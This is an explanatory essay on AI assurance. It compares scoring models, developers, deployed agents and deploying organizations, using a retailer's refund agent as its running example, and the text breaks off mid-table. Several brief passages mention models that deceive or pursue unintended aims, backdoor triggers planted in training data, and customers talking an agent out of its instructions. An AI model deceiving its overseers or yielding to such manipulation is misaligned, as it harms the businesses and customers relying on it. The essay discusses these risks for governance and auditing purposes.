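# Scoring the Companies That Deploy AI, and Not Only the Models

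## What can be scored in the AI supply chain

AI assurance means gathering evidence that an AI system, or an organization behind one, meets stated requirements, and having someone other than the builder check that evidence. Most of this work concerns the upstream end of the industry, where evaluators test models for dangerous abilities and bad behavior, and rating groups grade the companies that train them. But most organizations that use AI, such as banks, hospitals, shops and software firms, don't train models. They buy access to somebody else's model, build it into a product or an internal process, and run it. Whether assurance should also rate these organizations, or even mainly rate them, is an open question in AI governance. The question is hard partly because a "score" in this field can mean several different things.

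### Who controls what

An online retailer might have a customer-service agent on its website. When a customer writes that a lamp arrived broken, the agent finds the order, checks the complaint against the refund policy and calls a payment tool, which sends the money back. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which maintains a standard for AI agents, describes a similar hypothetical in its *Response to Consultation*, sent to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. In that hypothetical, the agent attempts an unauthorized refund or calls the wrong payment tool.

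At least four organizations are involved in the refund. The developer trains the model, tests it for weaknesses, and decides when to release new versions and retire old ones. None of this work is specific to lamps or refunds. The cloud host runs the model on its own machines and sells access to it. It also keeps customers' data separate and provides the basic tools for logins, permissions and log storage.

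The software vendor turns the model into a product. Its engineers pick a model version, write the standing instructions (the system prompt), connect the agent to order records and payment tools, filter its inputs and outputs, and build the screen where a person can approve or stop an action. The retailer then buys the product and sets it up. Its staff supply the refund policy and customer data, and decide which accounts the agent may touch, how much it may pay out before a human must approve, and whether to read the logs.

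Control over several of these items is shared. If the developer retires a version, the vendor has to move to another, and the retailer may find its agent behaving differently although nobody at the retailer changed anything. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group whose contributors include Cisco, IBM, Meta and Anthropic, has tried to sort out the overlaps. The principle of CoSAI's *AI Shared Responsibility Framework* (2026) is that each activity should have exactly one accountable party, even where another party does the work. Some of its assignments, with the framework's "application developer" standing for the software vendor and its "organization" for the retailer, are these:

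| Component | Accountable | Does the work |
|---|---|---|
| Safety of the model itself | Model developer | Model developer, with support from host and vendor |
| Fine-tuning (further training for a purpose) | Model developer | Software vendor |
| Connections to tools and data | Software vendor | Retailer |
| Safety systems in the application | Software vendor | Retailer |
| Identity and access | Retailer | Cloud host |
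| Human override | Retailer | Software vendor |

The override row shows why the split matters. The vendor has to build the mechanism, but only the retailer can decide when staff should use it and train them to do so. Responsibility for logs is divided in a similar way. CoSAI wants agents to log every tool call with its parameters, every human override and every attempt to cross a boundary. The host supplies the retention settings, and the organization running the agent decides what to keep.

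There is no final way to divide the AI supply chain into roles. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body that writes security guidance, spreads the 247 control objectives in its AI Controls Matrix across five roles, including a separate "orchestrated service provider" between the model and the application. A company's role also depends on what it buys. A retailer that builds its own agent on a cloud platform takes on responsibilities the vendor would otherwise have had, including the application's design and safety systems.

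If nobody settles these questions in advance, a court may. Air Canada's chatbot gave a passenger wrong information about bereavement fares, and the airline argued that the chatbot was a separate entity. It lost and had to pay the passenger $812.02. CoSAI's *Who's Responsible When AI Goes Wrong?* attributes the failure to a lack of clear responsibility within the airline for deciding what the chatbot could promise on its behalf.

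### Four things a score can describe

**The model.** A model score rates a model's behavior or capabilities without reference to a particular use. One example is RiskRubric, which the Cloud Security Alliance launched in 2025. *Announcing RiskRubric.ai* (Sima, 2025) reported that the service covered more than 40 models at launch and tested each with over 1,000 reliability prompts and over 200 adversarial ones. Testers repeat prompts to see how much the answers vary, try to break the model's safeguards, and probe it for leaks of training data. They also review what the developer discloses. The service combines the results into a score from 0 to 100 and a grade from A to F.

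A model's grade stays the same whether a retailer lets the agent pay out any sum or only lets it explain the refund policy. *Operational Assurance for LLM-Based Systems under Governance Opacity* (Pinacho-Davidson, 2026) distinguishes severity from operational risk. Severity describes properties of the model, such as how easily an attacker can manipulate it or how readily it produces harmful content, and testers can measure it before anyone has chosen an application. Operational risk arises when those properties interact with real users, sensitive information and an institution's processes. If a persistent customer can talk a model out of its instructions, the model has that flaw in every deployment, but the flaw costs money only where the model can use a payment tool.

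The Alliance itself now considers model grades incomplete. In *RiskRubric Updates*, Catteddu (2026) wrote that assessing only the model leaves "substantial attack surface unmeasured", and announced that RiskRubric would extend to agents and to MCP servers, which give models access to outside tools through a common protocol. The revision also drops "Reputation", one of the six original components, which had carried 5% of the weight, because it mixed the vendor's track record with the model's behavior. It adds "Excessive Agency", worth 16%, which covers whether a system stays within its scope. Even a grade for an agent would presumably describe the product as the vendor ships it, not the permissions a retailer has given it.

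**The developer as an organization.** A rater can examine a company's policies and practices for managing risk. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues at the research group SaferAI scored twelve developers on their safety frameworks, which set out how they will identify and limit catastrophic risks from their models. They used 65 weighted criteria, adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and grouped them into four equally weighted dimensions of identifying risks, analyzing them, treating them, and governing the process.

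The scores were low, with a median of 18%. Anthropic led with 34%, OpenAI had 33%, and Cohere came last with 8%. A company that combined the best provisions from all twelve on each criterion would have scored only 51%, though that is nearly three times the median. The gap between the median and the best available provisions was widest in governance, at 20% compared with 75%.

These scores rate documents, and Stelling and colleagues say that a company may do more than it publishes or less than it promises. They cite xAI, which released Grok 4 without a model card although its framework committed it to sharing evaluation results. The ranking also depends on what a rater counts as evidence. Meta scored 21% and Google DeepMind 20% in this ranking, but AI Lab Watch, which considers a broader range of safety practices, gave DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. Two smaller cautions are that SaferAI had helped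 to write the framework of G42, which came third, and that the team scored Anthropic on its May 2025 policy, which the company replaced in February 2026.

**The deployed system** is the model together with its prompts, data, tools, permissions, monitoring and human approvals in one setting. For the retailer, it is the refund agent with its payment tool and its limit. Such a system can have problems that the model inside it does not. *Transparent Information Flow Modeling for Role-Aware AI Act Assessment* (Brännström, Xanthopoulou and Jiang, 2026) examines a vendor's recruitment tool, the hiring process of a municipality that planned to use it, and ways of combining the two. The vendor's own tests had found no detectable bias by gender or ethnicity in its most used scoring models. But in some cases human assessors did the scoring instead, using the whole interview, and the recruiter's screen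 did not show which scores came from people. Recruiters also could not edit the scores, which made it much easier to accept the machine's ranking than to take responsibility for a different one. The vendor's risk assessment had concentrated on the models' accuracy and fairness and did not fully address these problems, which tests of the scoring models alone would not have found. This is one case, and the analysis identifies places where bias could enter rather than measuring harm to applicants.

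**The deployer as an organization.** A deployer score rates how well an organization controls the AI it runs, and it can be a grade, a certificate or an insurance price. A rater would want to know whether the retailer has a list of all its agents, who may widen an agent's permissions, whether anyone reads the logs, and how fast staff can shut something down. This differs from scoring the refund agent, because the retailer might run thirty agents, and any one of them could be set up better or worse than the company's overall controls would lead a rater to expect. For example, a well-organized company can still give one agent a badly chosen limit.

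### "Provider" and "deployer" in EU law

European law draws these distinctions differently. *Article 3* of the EU AI Act defines a "provider" as a person or organization that develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts the system into service under its own name or trademark. A "deployer" uses an AI system under its own authority, other than for personal, non-professional purposes. So the software vendor that sells the refund agent under its own brand is the provider of that system, even though it has never trained a model, and the developer is the provider of the model.

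Under the European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), a company that develops a chatbot in-house and puts it into service under its own name, purely for its own use, counts as a provider. The same company can also be a deployer. A deployer does not need technical control of the system, because the Commission interprets "authority" as taking responsibility for the decision to use the system and for how the organization uses it. The retailer is therefore a deployer if it buys the vendor's agent off the shelf, and both a provider and a deployer if it builds its own. The Act attaches different duties to each role.

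A scheme that rated only "deployers" in the EU sense would miss the vendor, which writes the prompts and builds the approval screen. From here on, except in discussions of EU law, "deployer" means an organization that builds a model into a product or process and operates it. This includes the vendor, the retailer, and a developer that runs a chatbot on its own model.

### What a score is for

A score is useful if it changes what somebody does. A developer or cloud host might use one to decide which customers get access to a powerful model, and a buyer might use one to choose between products. An insurer could use a score to set premiums, and a regulator could use it to decide whom to inspect or penalize.

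These decisions need different things from a score. A rough grade may be good enough for choosing which fifty companies out of a thousand to inspect, since the inspections will correct many of the mistakes, but it would be a poor basis for a fine. An insurer needs more than a ranking, because setting a price requires some estimate of how much larger a badly run company's expected losses are. A buyer mostly needs the score to cover the product being sold. RiskRubric can help the vendor choose a model, but it gives the retailer little information about the agent it is about to switch on.

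Penalties also depend on what counts as a breach. California's law SB-53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own safety framework, but Stelling and colleagues point out that the legal meaning of a violation is still unclear, and many of the frameworks they read use phrases such as "may consider". Some assessors would keep the decision about what risk is acceptable out of the score. In the refund hypothetical, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company has the assessor report findings and remaining risk, and lets the institution decide whether to accept that risk.

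People hold three main positions on where assurance should put most of its effort. Some would score the deployer, because the harm an AI system does depends largely on how well the organization running it controls access, monitors the system and responds to problems. Others would score the model and its developer, because a defect in a widely used model reaches every customer and the developer is best placed to find and fix it. Still others would score each deployed system, because neither a good model nor a careful company guarantees that a particular agent has the right tools, permissions and limits.

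## The case for scoring the deployer

The argument for scoring deployers starts with what auditors can get access to. A retailer that rents a model can't see how the developer trained it, and can rarely insist that the developer let an auditor in. Pinacho-Davidson treats this as normal for anyone who buys AI as a service, and argues that an audit can still learn something from the application, meaning the model as an organization has built it into a product and released it to users.

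The reasoning comes from "zero trust", a principle in computer security. Engineers who follow it assume that no part of a network is safe by default, and they keep checking every interaction they can. A buyer can check a lot about its own application and some things about the model, since it can at least send test prompts, but hardly anything about the company that trained the model.

### What an auditor can see

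The philosopher Luciano Floridi and colleagues had earlier proposed auditing AI at three layers: the governance of the developer, the model, and the application. Pinacho-Davidson takes five ethical principles through these layers and asks what an auditor would have to go on. In condensed form:

| Principle | Developer's governance | Model | Application |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doing good | Stated mission | Unclear, since the model has many purposes | Results in actual use |
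| Avoiding harm | Internal processes, speculative risks | Experiments and simulated attacks | Measurable risks in a known setting |
| Autonomy | General policies on interaction | Tests for manipulation and dependence | Effects on real users |
| Fairness | Methods for reducing bias | Hypothetical cases | Effects on particular groups |
| Explainability | Documents about development | Little, because the model is opaque | Logs and records of decisions |

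When checking a model for fairness in hiring, an auditor at the developer could read how staff chose and cleaned the training data. An auditor with only the model has to invent candidates and compare the model's answers, and the result depends on which candidates they invent. At a company that already screens people with the model, the auditor can look at what happened to the applicants. That company is also subject to some country's employment law, so a person it has harmed can file a complaint under that law.

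The audit has two stages. Testers first probe the model from outside, with scanning tools such as Garak and Promptfoo. These tools mostly measure how often a model fails. Pinacho-Davidson would add a severity rating, modeled on the one security teams use for software flaws, in which a bad behavior is rated worse the less effort it takes to produce. A chatbot that gives dangerous advice in ordinary conversation gets a worse rating than one that does so only under an elaborate attack, because ordinary users may run into the problem by accident. Testers therefore increase the pressure in steps to find the point at which the model fails.

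To get from severity to operational risk, the auditor needs the second stage, which draws on partial knowledge of the deployment, including the institution's rules, its users and the dangers of its line of business. For a refund agent, the auditor would check answers against the retailer's own policy. Pinacho-Davidson also wants a digitally signed record of every relevant interaction, listing the sources the system retrieved and the components involved, so that somebody can reconstruct it later. He expects auditing to be continuous, since a model update or a new document can change how the system behaves.

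He reports no trial of this procedure, so the case for it rests on the argument about access. That argument is strong for buyers of closed models but weaker for models that anyone can download and examine, although the training process for those often stays hidden too.

### The "factory-gate fallacy"

*Why AI safety should live wherever AI is deployed*, a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, is written for people who want to reduce AI risk and assume they should therefore join a leading AI lab. Its author, who works in security at a software company, calls the thinking behind this assumption the "factory-gate fallacy", the idea that the work of making a product safe ends where the product is made.

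Most of the evidence is a comparison with older industries. Airlines and the firms that maintain their planes must run their own safety management systems, however well Boeing or Airbus built the planes. Every food processor does its own hazard analysis, and US rules from 1992 require the same of companies that operate hazardous chemical plants. Hospitals watch for faults in medical devices already on the market, and American banking guidance makes banks responsible for checking the models they buy.

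The comparison rests on a theory of accidents. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer, holds that accidents in complex systems come mainly from failures to control how the parts interact. Those interactions exist in full only when the system is running. Jens Rasmussen, who studied industrial risk, argued that organizations under pressure to save money and effort drift toward unsafe practice, usually without anyone deciding to. An AI developer may see a customer's prompts, but it can't see whether the customer's staff still read what they approve.

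The comparison supports the essay's case less than the author suggests. Aviation authorities also certify aircraft designs, and drug regulators approve medicines before anyone may sell them, so these precedents support assessing both makers and operators. Cybersecurity, the field on the list most similar to AI safety, is a discouraging example. According to the essay, companies employ about one to one and a half security staff per hundred employees, with poor results. The author also concedes that for the worst dangers, such as help with biological weapons, no amount of skill among deployers can replace testing and training at the labs.

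In this essay, the author wants every organization that adopts AI to have somebody responsible for its safety, but does not propose that anyone grade the result, as a deployer score would.

### Regulating use instead of models

There is a parallel debate in public policy about what the law should regulate. The AI researcher Andrew Ng compares a model to an electric motor, which can go into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. According to *How should AI be regulated?*, he thinks lawmakers should regulate the blenders and the bombs, because making motor manufacturers liable for every product would limit what anyone could build with motors.

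*Why Context, Not Compute, is the Key to AI Governance* (Frazier and Reddie, 2025) uses an analogy with cars. A fleet of small Fiats driven by inexperienced teenagers at 90 miles an hour is more dangerous than a fleet of large Ford pickups driven by careful adults at 10. The analogy fits the case for scoring deployers, since the deployer corresponds to the driver. But the paper's proposed remedy applies to developers, who would disclose what data they trained on so that raters can judge which uses a model suits.

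Stoica (2026) makes the broadest version of this case in *We don’t imprison humans preemptively based on the capability to commit crime*. He argues that to establish safety before release, testers would have to foresee every task, tool and setting, including tools not yet invented. He would keep such tests as a baseline but rely mainly on continuous, independent assessment of systems in use, with duties that grow with a system's impact and autonomy. Stoica co-founded Databricks, Anyscale and Arena, which all have a commercial stake in how governments regulate AI.

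An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University compares AI policy to the response to Hurricane Katrina. After the storm, the authorities treated the broken levee as the hazard and built a $14.5 billion flood-control system, but weakened public services and crumbling infrastructure had also contributed to the nearly 1,400 deaths. According to the essay, AI policy experts make a similar mistake by reducing the hazard in one component, usually the model, and assuming that less harm will follow.

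The essay recommends that deployers assess and reduce the risks of the specific uses they run, but says they should not have to cover every risk that AI might pose. It also argues that they should not do this work alone, because companies lack independence and their routines can filter out the information about risk that a regulator needs. It therefore recommends that governments require or encourage deployers to bring in outside experts. Together, these recommendations amount to a case for outside scrutiny of each use a deployer runs.

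Supporters of regulating how AI is used can still want just as much attention paid to models. In *Should We Regulate Frontier AI or the Sectors Using It?*, Howell (2026) thinks that managing risk in the industries that apply AI is as important as managing the risks of frontier models, and that developers shouldn't have to manage all the risk themselves.

### Four premises

None of these authors asks for a grade covering a whole deployer. To get there from what they do argue, one needs roughly four premises:

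1. The controls that decide how much harm a system does are mostly in the deployer's hands.
2. One organization runs many systems, and its habits carry over from one to the next.
3. Models change faster than organizations do.
4. Deployers already answer to regulators.

The premise about controls has the most support. CoSAI's division of labor makes the organization running an agent accountable for access and human override. The LessWrong essay adds that some attacks, such as hijacking an agent's goal or misusing its tools, become possible only once somebody has given the model data and permissions. A score based on things the deployer can change also gives the deployer a reason to change them. Measuring how much harm these controls prevent requires experiments and incident records.

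Deployers don't hold all the controls, though. A developer can see attack patterns across all its customers, which no single customer can. Some harms also involve many organizations. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay discusses sexual images that people make or share without the subject's consent. Model developers, dataset suppliers, hosting sites, search engines and payment companies each hold part of the remedy, so a good score for any one of them would not mean that a victim could get a full remedy.

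It is harder to judge whether habits carry over from one system to the next. Rasmussen's theory gives a reason to expect that they do, since pressure to cut costs tends to affect a whole firm. *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), an interview study, separates features of AI systems from features of the organizations around them. Among the organizational features, governance varied most. One organization required human approval as a matter of policy, while most of the enterprise-services firms were somewhere between emerging guidelines and documented policies. Raters could therefore use governance to tell deployers apart, at least if they ask about the right things. Asking whether a person stays in the loop would not have distinguished these organizations, because that was the default throughout the study.

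But the interviews only compare organizations with each other. The premise also requires the systems inside one organization to resemble each other, and a difference in policy between two banks is no evidence that either bank runs its thirtieth agent as well as its first.

Models can change faster than organizations. Dhar and Sedoc (2026), in *The Solution to AI's Alignment Problem is Precise Guardrails*, describe DBOT, a team of AI agents they built to value shares the way a finance professor at their university does. They found that OpenAI's latest model, which was supposed to flatter users less, was also gloomier about financial markets, which they assume was an accident. A grade for the previous model could not have revealed this change, but an organization that retests after each update might have noticed it.

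Legislators have the same trouble. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) gives the example of SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. In September 2024, the month the governor vetoed it, OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics but almost certainly fell below that threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan conclude that the law should regulate organizations, as it often does in finance and insurance, where risky products also change quickly.

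The organizations they have in mind are the developers of the most powerful models, of which the United States has five to ten. If fast-changing models are a reason to rate organizations, they are at least as good a reason to rate developers. Organizations also change. Rasmussen's theory of drift describes how a company gets worse without announcing it, so anyone who relies on him for the importance of habits should expect a deployer's score to become outdated too, even if it lasts longer than a model's.

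Some deployers already have regulators, whether or not they use AI. Banks have banking supervisors, and hospitals have health authorities. A paper from the Hoover Institution argues that governing how people apply AI within a jurisdiction is potentially workable, but that no jurisdiction can by itself limit what frontier developers around the world create. An article in Tech Policy Press argues that the United States should rely on existing agencies, which know their sectors but need more money and more experts. Regulators can also prompt companies to set up compliance departments, which a rater can examine. Dhar and Sedoc write that this happened in finance, where regulators fined many brokers and banks in the 1990s, and new rules and compliance departments followed.

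*Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) predicts that this reliance on old law will cause trouble. It compares laws written for other industries and purposes to the shortcuts programmers take to ship software on time, which make every later change harder. It calls on Congress to rework these laws and create a new expert agency. Britain's experience gives this view some support. In 2022 its government told existing regulators to govern AI lightly at the point of use, but after ChatGPT appeared it also set up an AI Safety Institute, amid concern that this approach might not be enough.

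Cost is another problem. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that rules on use are often more burdensome than rules on models, partly because the expense of complying discourages customers from adopting AI. A mandatory score would add to that expense, which would be a heavier burden for a small online shop than for a bank.

### From one application to a whole organization

The most obvious objection is that nearly all of this supports auditing applications rather than rating the companies that run them. A company with excellent policies can still operate one system recklessly. Pinacho-Davidson audits applications, the Knight essay uses the specific use as its unit of analysis, and Stoica wants to assess how systems behave.

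Assessors may examine an organization without rating it. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) contains a template for an outside assessor's report. The assessor interviews staff about how they work and reads the documents they produce, but rates only one named AI system. The system gets a rating from 1 to 4 overall and another for each of five stages, from framing the problem to deployment and monitoring. The lowest rating means that the assessor didn't get enough access to judge.

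Pinacho-Davidson distrusts the governance layer because an auditor there mostly finds mission statements and policies, with few binding rules behind them. He is writing about developers, but the same concern applies when a rater grades a bank on its AI policies. Working downstream is an advantage because assessors can see running systems, so a deployer score has that advantage only if the assessor examines some of them.

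The best reply from supporters of deployer scores is that some controls belong to the company as a whole, not to any one system. If a developer changes a model that all thirty of the retailer's agents depend on, one change-control process determines whether anybody tests the agents before customers use the new version. If an agent starts sending money to the wrong people at night, the company needs someone on call with the authority to stop it. An auditor who studied only the refund agent might treat these controls as background, although every agent depends on them.

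The LessWrong essay also suggests a scale for staffing. An organization whose AI affects fewer than 1,000 people a week would need one part-time owner with the power to halt a deployment. Between 1,000 and a million people, it would need a named function with full-time staff. Above a million, it would need separate people to own the systems, validate them and audit the work. A rater could check most of this fairly easily, though the thresholds are the author's own suggestion.

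How well the reply works depends on what the score is used for. Suppose, for illustration, that 20% of the variation in how safely agents run comes from the company that operates them, and 80% from the individual agent. A perfect measure of the company would explain only 20% of the variation between single agents. It would explain 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8/30), or about 88%, of the variation between company averages if each average covered thirty agents, because the individual differences mostly cancel out. An insurer covering all thirty agents at a company could make good use of the company's score, but a customer dealing with one agent would learn little from it.

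That calculation assumes that the agents' faults are independent and that only the average matters. If one reckless agent can cause most of a year's losses, the insurer is not much better off than the customer.

Organization-level scores already exist, at least as proposals. *The Moral Check* (2026) would require an organization to score at least 80 out of 100 and meet a further pass-or-fail condition before deploying high-consequence AI. The Agentic AI Governance Maturity Model has five levels across twelve areas of governance. *The CASE Framework* (2026) notes that simulations link the maturity model's higher levels to fewer incidents, but also that models of this type measure whether governance activities exist and how widely an organization has adopted them. *AgentStripes* (2026) examined maturity, readiness and governance models for agents and found none that reported how well raters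 agree on the levels they assign.

It is also hard to choose what to count. The LessWrong essay cites a survey of 2,527 business decision-makers by Sinch, a communications company. Among organizations running AI agents that talk to customers, 74% had shut one down or rolled it back, and the figure rose to 81% among those with fully mature governance. The essay attributes the higher figure to mature organizations noticing more failures and having the authority to act on them. That is plausible, but these organizations may also run more agents, or more ambitious ones, and the two percentages don't show which explanation is right. A rater who counted rollbacks against a company could end up rewarding companies that never check their agents for failures.

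Organization-wide controls also cover only the systems the organization knows about. *The CASE Framework* reports that the Agentic AI Governance Maturity Model includes "shadow agents" and permissions that gradually widen in its catalog of problems. If a team at the retailer connects an agent to the payment tool without telling anyone, nobody will retest it after a model update, and the person on call won't know it exists. An assessor could search for unlisted agents and inspect a sample of the listed ones. This would make the company's score more trustworthy, but also considerably more expensive to produce.

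## The case for scoring the model and its developer

Inspecting deployers one by one is slow because there are so many of them. Anthropic said in September 2025 that it had more than 300,000 business customers. Suppose a country can pay for 10,000 days of expert inspection a year. Inspectors could spend 1,000 days on each of ten frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, or about 15 minutes on each of Anthropic's business customers.

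That comparison is a little unfair, since customers could pay for their own assessments and nobody needs to inspect every lamp shop. But Ball and Ramakrishnan expect governments to be short of technical competence and attention for some time, whatever their budgets, and would have them focus on the few companies at the frontier.

### Why start upstream

One reason to look at developers is that some problems enter a model during training. Ball and Ramakrishnan include deception and the pursuit of unintended aims among these problems. A retailer that deploys a refund agent with such a problem has little chance of noticing it. The retailer may even be the victim, and rules about how businesses use a model do little to protect them from a model that defrauds them. An attacker can also plant text in the training data that makes the model misbehave when it encounters a particular trigger. A buyer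 who doesn't know the trigger is unlikely to find it by testing.

But training doesn't fully determine what a model can do. Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge that newer models do better on many tasks when given more computing power to think about a question, and that the software around a model can add to its capabilities. Whoever runs the model controls some of this. A tester can give the model plenty of both, but the result holds only up to the amounts tested. So the argument from training is probably stronger for dispositions, such as a tendency to deceive, than for capabilities.

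Developers can also repair things that deployers can't. If customers can talk the refund agent out of its instructions, the retailer can lower the payment limit or add a filter, which protects one shop. The developer can train the weakness out of the next version, which protects every customer who moves to it. (Anyone running an old version, or a downloaded copy of an open model, misses the repair.)

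Pinacho-Davidson accepts that auditors can rarely inspect a developer from the inside, but supporters of developer scores want the law to require developers to give auditors that access.

Ball and Ramakrishnan use HB 1709, a bill that Texas lawmakers considered until March 2025, to show what can happen otherwise. It would have required developers, distributors and business users of AI, other than small businesses, to write risk plans and impact assessments for systems that affect people's access to things like jobs, loans and health care. The bill defined "decision" so broadly that a company might have needed an assessment before advertising a job on social media, because the site's algorithm chooses who sees the advertisement. Business users would also have had to answer technical questions about their systems that AI researchers might struggle with.

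Concern that developers will shift responsibility to the companies that use their models predates the Texas bill. In April 2023, while the EU was still negotiating its AI Act, the AI Now Institute, a research group in New York, and other experts published a statement arguing against leaving general-purpose AI out of the law. They said that if rules covered only the final application, developers could profit from downstream uses of their models without being responsible for those uses. They also said that a standard legal disclaimer should not release a developer from responsibility. The final Act places duties on providers of general-purpose models, though developers can still limit their liability by contract.

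This is a good argument for giving developers duties, but it doesn't show that deployers should have none. A deployer score would shift the burden unfairly if it marked the retailer down for a defect that only the developer could have found, but it could fairly mark the retailer down for setting a careless payment limit.

### Scoring the model

The upstream case has two versions, and the older one is for scoring the model. A model score can be a detailed grade like RiskRubric's, but lawmakers have mostly used thresholds, which amount to a score with two values. Developers take on duties only for models above the threshold.

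The usual threshold is based on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, set a provisional reporting threshold of 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The European Commission can also add models below that threshold, using criteria that include test results and the number of users.

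Bullock and colleagues (2024) explain in *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* that compute thresholds are appealing because outsiders can check compute and developers can estimate it before training, so they know early whether the law will apply. Toner and Fist, who summarized a series of expert workshops on frontier regulation in 2023, add that a high threshold automatically spares small developers, because only rich companies can afford models above it.

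The weakness is that compute stands in for capability, and capability stands in for risk. Either link can fail. Toner and Fist compare compute thresholds to the American rule that banks must report transactions above $10,000, which led people to split large payments into smaller ones. They expect developers to become just as creative in accounting for compute. There is plenty of room for it, since Ball and Ramakrishnan list several things that a law would have to settle:

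- whether to count the computing power that produced artificial training data
- whether to count a training run twice if it crashes and starts again from a saved point
- what to do about a model that goes on learning after release

Two versions of California's SB 1047, which probably would not have covered o1-mini, show how hard it is to define which models a law should cover. The version the state senate passed in May 2024 covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations and any model likely to perform as well as a 2024 model of that size. The second test would have covered small but capable models. The final version dropped it and covered only models that exceeded the threshold and cost more than $100 million to train. Bullock and colleagues observe that the senate's definition guarded against covering too little as training methods improved, while the final one guarded against covering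 too much as computing became cheaper.

Lawmakers could instead base the threshold on dangerous capabilities. This would target the risk more directly, but experts disagree about which capabilities are dangerous and how to measure them. Also, if a developer's duties begin when it discovers a dangerous capability, it has a reason not to look for one. Outside testers would help, provided that something other than their own findings triggers the testing.

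### Scoring the developer

Ball and Ramakrishnan prefer a trigger that depends on the company. Their example is annual spending of more than $1 billion on research and development for advanced AI. Once a company is covered, regulators could look at everything it does that creates serious risk, whether or not a particular model is involved.

One argument for scoring the developer as well as the model is based on a comparison between drugs and banks. A medicine doesn't usually become more dangerous because of something its maker does after it leaves the factory, so it makes sense to approve the medicine. A bank's products depend on how well the bank runs from day to day, and a failure in its processes can make a safe product risky overnight. AI companies mostly sell a continuing service, which looks more like banking.

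Some risks wouldn't appear in any test of a single model. A foreign government could steal a secret training method and build its own powerful system. A badly vetted employee could sabotage the company's safety controls. Or a developer might have one model that acts skillfully on its own but has no dangerous knowledge of biology, and a much weaker model that has that knowledge. Each could pass its own test even though connecting them would be dangerous.

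Regulating the company also avoids the need to define what counts as a new model. A law that requires a report for each new model needs that definition, which is hard to write because developers constantly adjust models and combine them with other software. A covered company could instead report at regular intervals on any dangerous capabilities it has found in any of its models or systems.

Ball and Ramakrishnan consider two ways a rule for the biggest-spending companies might fail. Companies could split their spending among subsidiaries to stay under the threshold, but courts and regulators already have methods for dealing with that in banking, labor and bankruptcy law. The harder problem is that dangerous capabilities could spread to many smaller developers, whom the rule would not cover. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that they have no very good answer to this.

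### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent experts use confidential information to check developers' claims about safety and security. The audit would cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behavior, theft of models or data, and social effects such as addiction to AI.

Like Ball and Ramakrishnan, *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes examining the whole company. It warns about "abstraction errors", in which an auditor tests one component and draws a conclusion about the entire system or organization. It argues that risk comes from the interaction of software, computing hardware and governance, and that a model can do harm even if the company never releases it. The agreement between the two papers is weaker evidence than it looks, because Ball and Ramakrishnan are among the many contributors to *Frontier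 AI Auditing*. Staff of SaferAI, which rates developers, and of the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company also contributed.

Audits differ in how much trust they deserve, so the proposal has four AI Assurance Levels:

1. **AAL-1** corresponds to the best of current practice. The auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can mostly speak about one particular system. For the model behind the refund agent, this might mean confirming that the tested version resists a given set of attacks.
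2. **AAL-2** gives the auditor more confidential information and relies less on the company's own statements. The auditor also looks at risks across the company, which might include how managers decide that a model is ready for release.
3. **AAL-3** goes further in the same direction. The auditor takes fewer assumptions for granted and examines the full range of relevant systems, processes and risks.
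4. **AAL-4** is for auditors who can rule out that the company has deceived them about anything important.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI generally, which they define as anything up to a year behind the best systems. They recommend AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. Neither of the top two levels is feasible yet, so even a good audit can't rule out that a developer has hidden something serious.

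These levels describe how much confidence an audit deserves, though they are easy to mistake for safety grades. A company could receive an alarming report at AAL-2 or a reassuring one at AAL-1, so a buyer who compared two developers by level alone would learn which one had allowed the more thorough audit, but not which one was safer.

Audit findings would also expire. Brundage and colleagues think a conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks if the developer changes the model or the software around it, or if people start using it differently. Each finding should therefore state its assumptions and lapse when any of them stops being true. Auditors would review slow-changing things like governance and safety culture periodically, reexamine the company after a major release or serious incident, and use automated monitoring for what changes fastest. This timetable and the case for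 deployer scores both rely on the premise that organizations change more slowly than models.

### Which organizations matter

Supporters of developer audits and supporters of deployer scores also agree on other points. Ball and Ramakrishnan write that "there is no such thing as a safe model per se". They see safety mainly as a property of the systems and processes around a model, which is very close to the view of advocates of deployer scores. Ball and Ramakrishnan also want continuous monitoring of widely used systems.

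The disagreement is about who runs the most important systems. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect the most widely deployed systems, which could therefore do the most widespread damage, to stay mainly under the control of frontier developers. This is reasonable for a popular chatbot, because the company that trained the model also writes the prompts, connects the tools and monitors the logs. An audit of the whole company could then cover its work as both developer and deployer. Their argument is less convincing for the refund agent, because the vendor and the retailer make most of the choices about prompts, tools and monitoring.

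The case for examining developers also depends on the kind of harm. Toner and Fist concede that discrimination, disinformation and job losses don't arise mainly from the most advanced systems, so a policy aimed only at the frontier wouldn't address them. The case is strongest for rare and enormous harms, such as a model helping somebody build a weapon, and much weaker for harms like an unfair hiring tool built on a mediocre model.

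### Three laws about developers

American lawmakers have written this view into two state laws and a federal bill. Each combines a compute threshold of 10^26 operations with a test of the company's size. Ball and Ramakrishnan regard this hybrid as a sensible intermediate step.

| Law | Who it covers | Main duties | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
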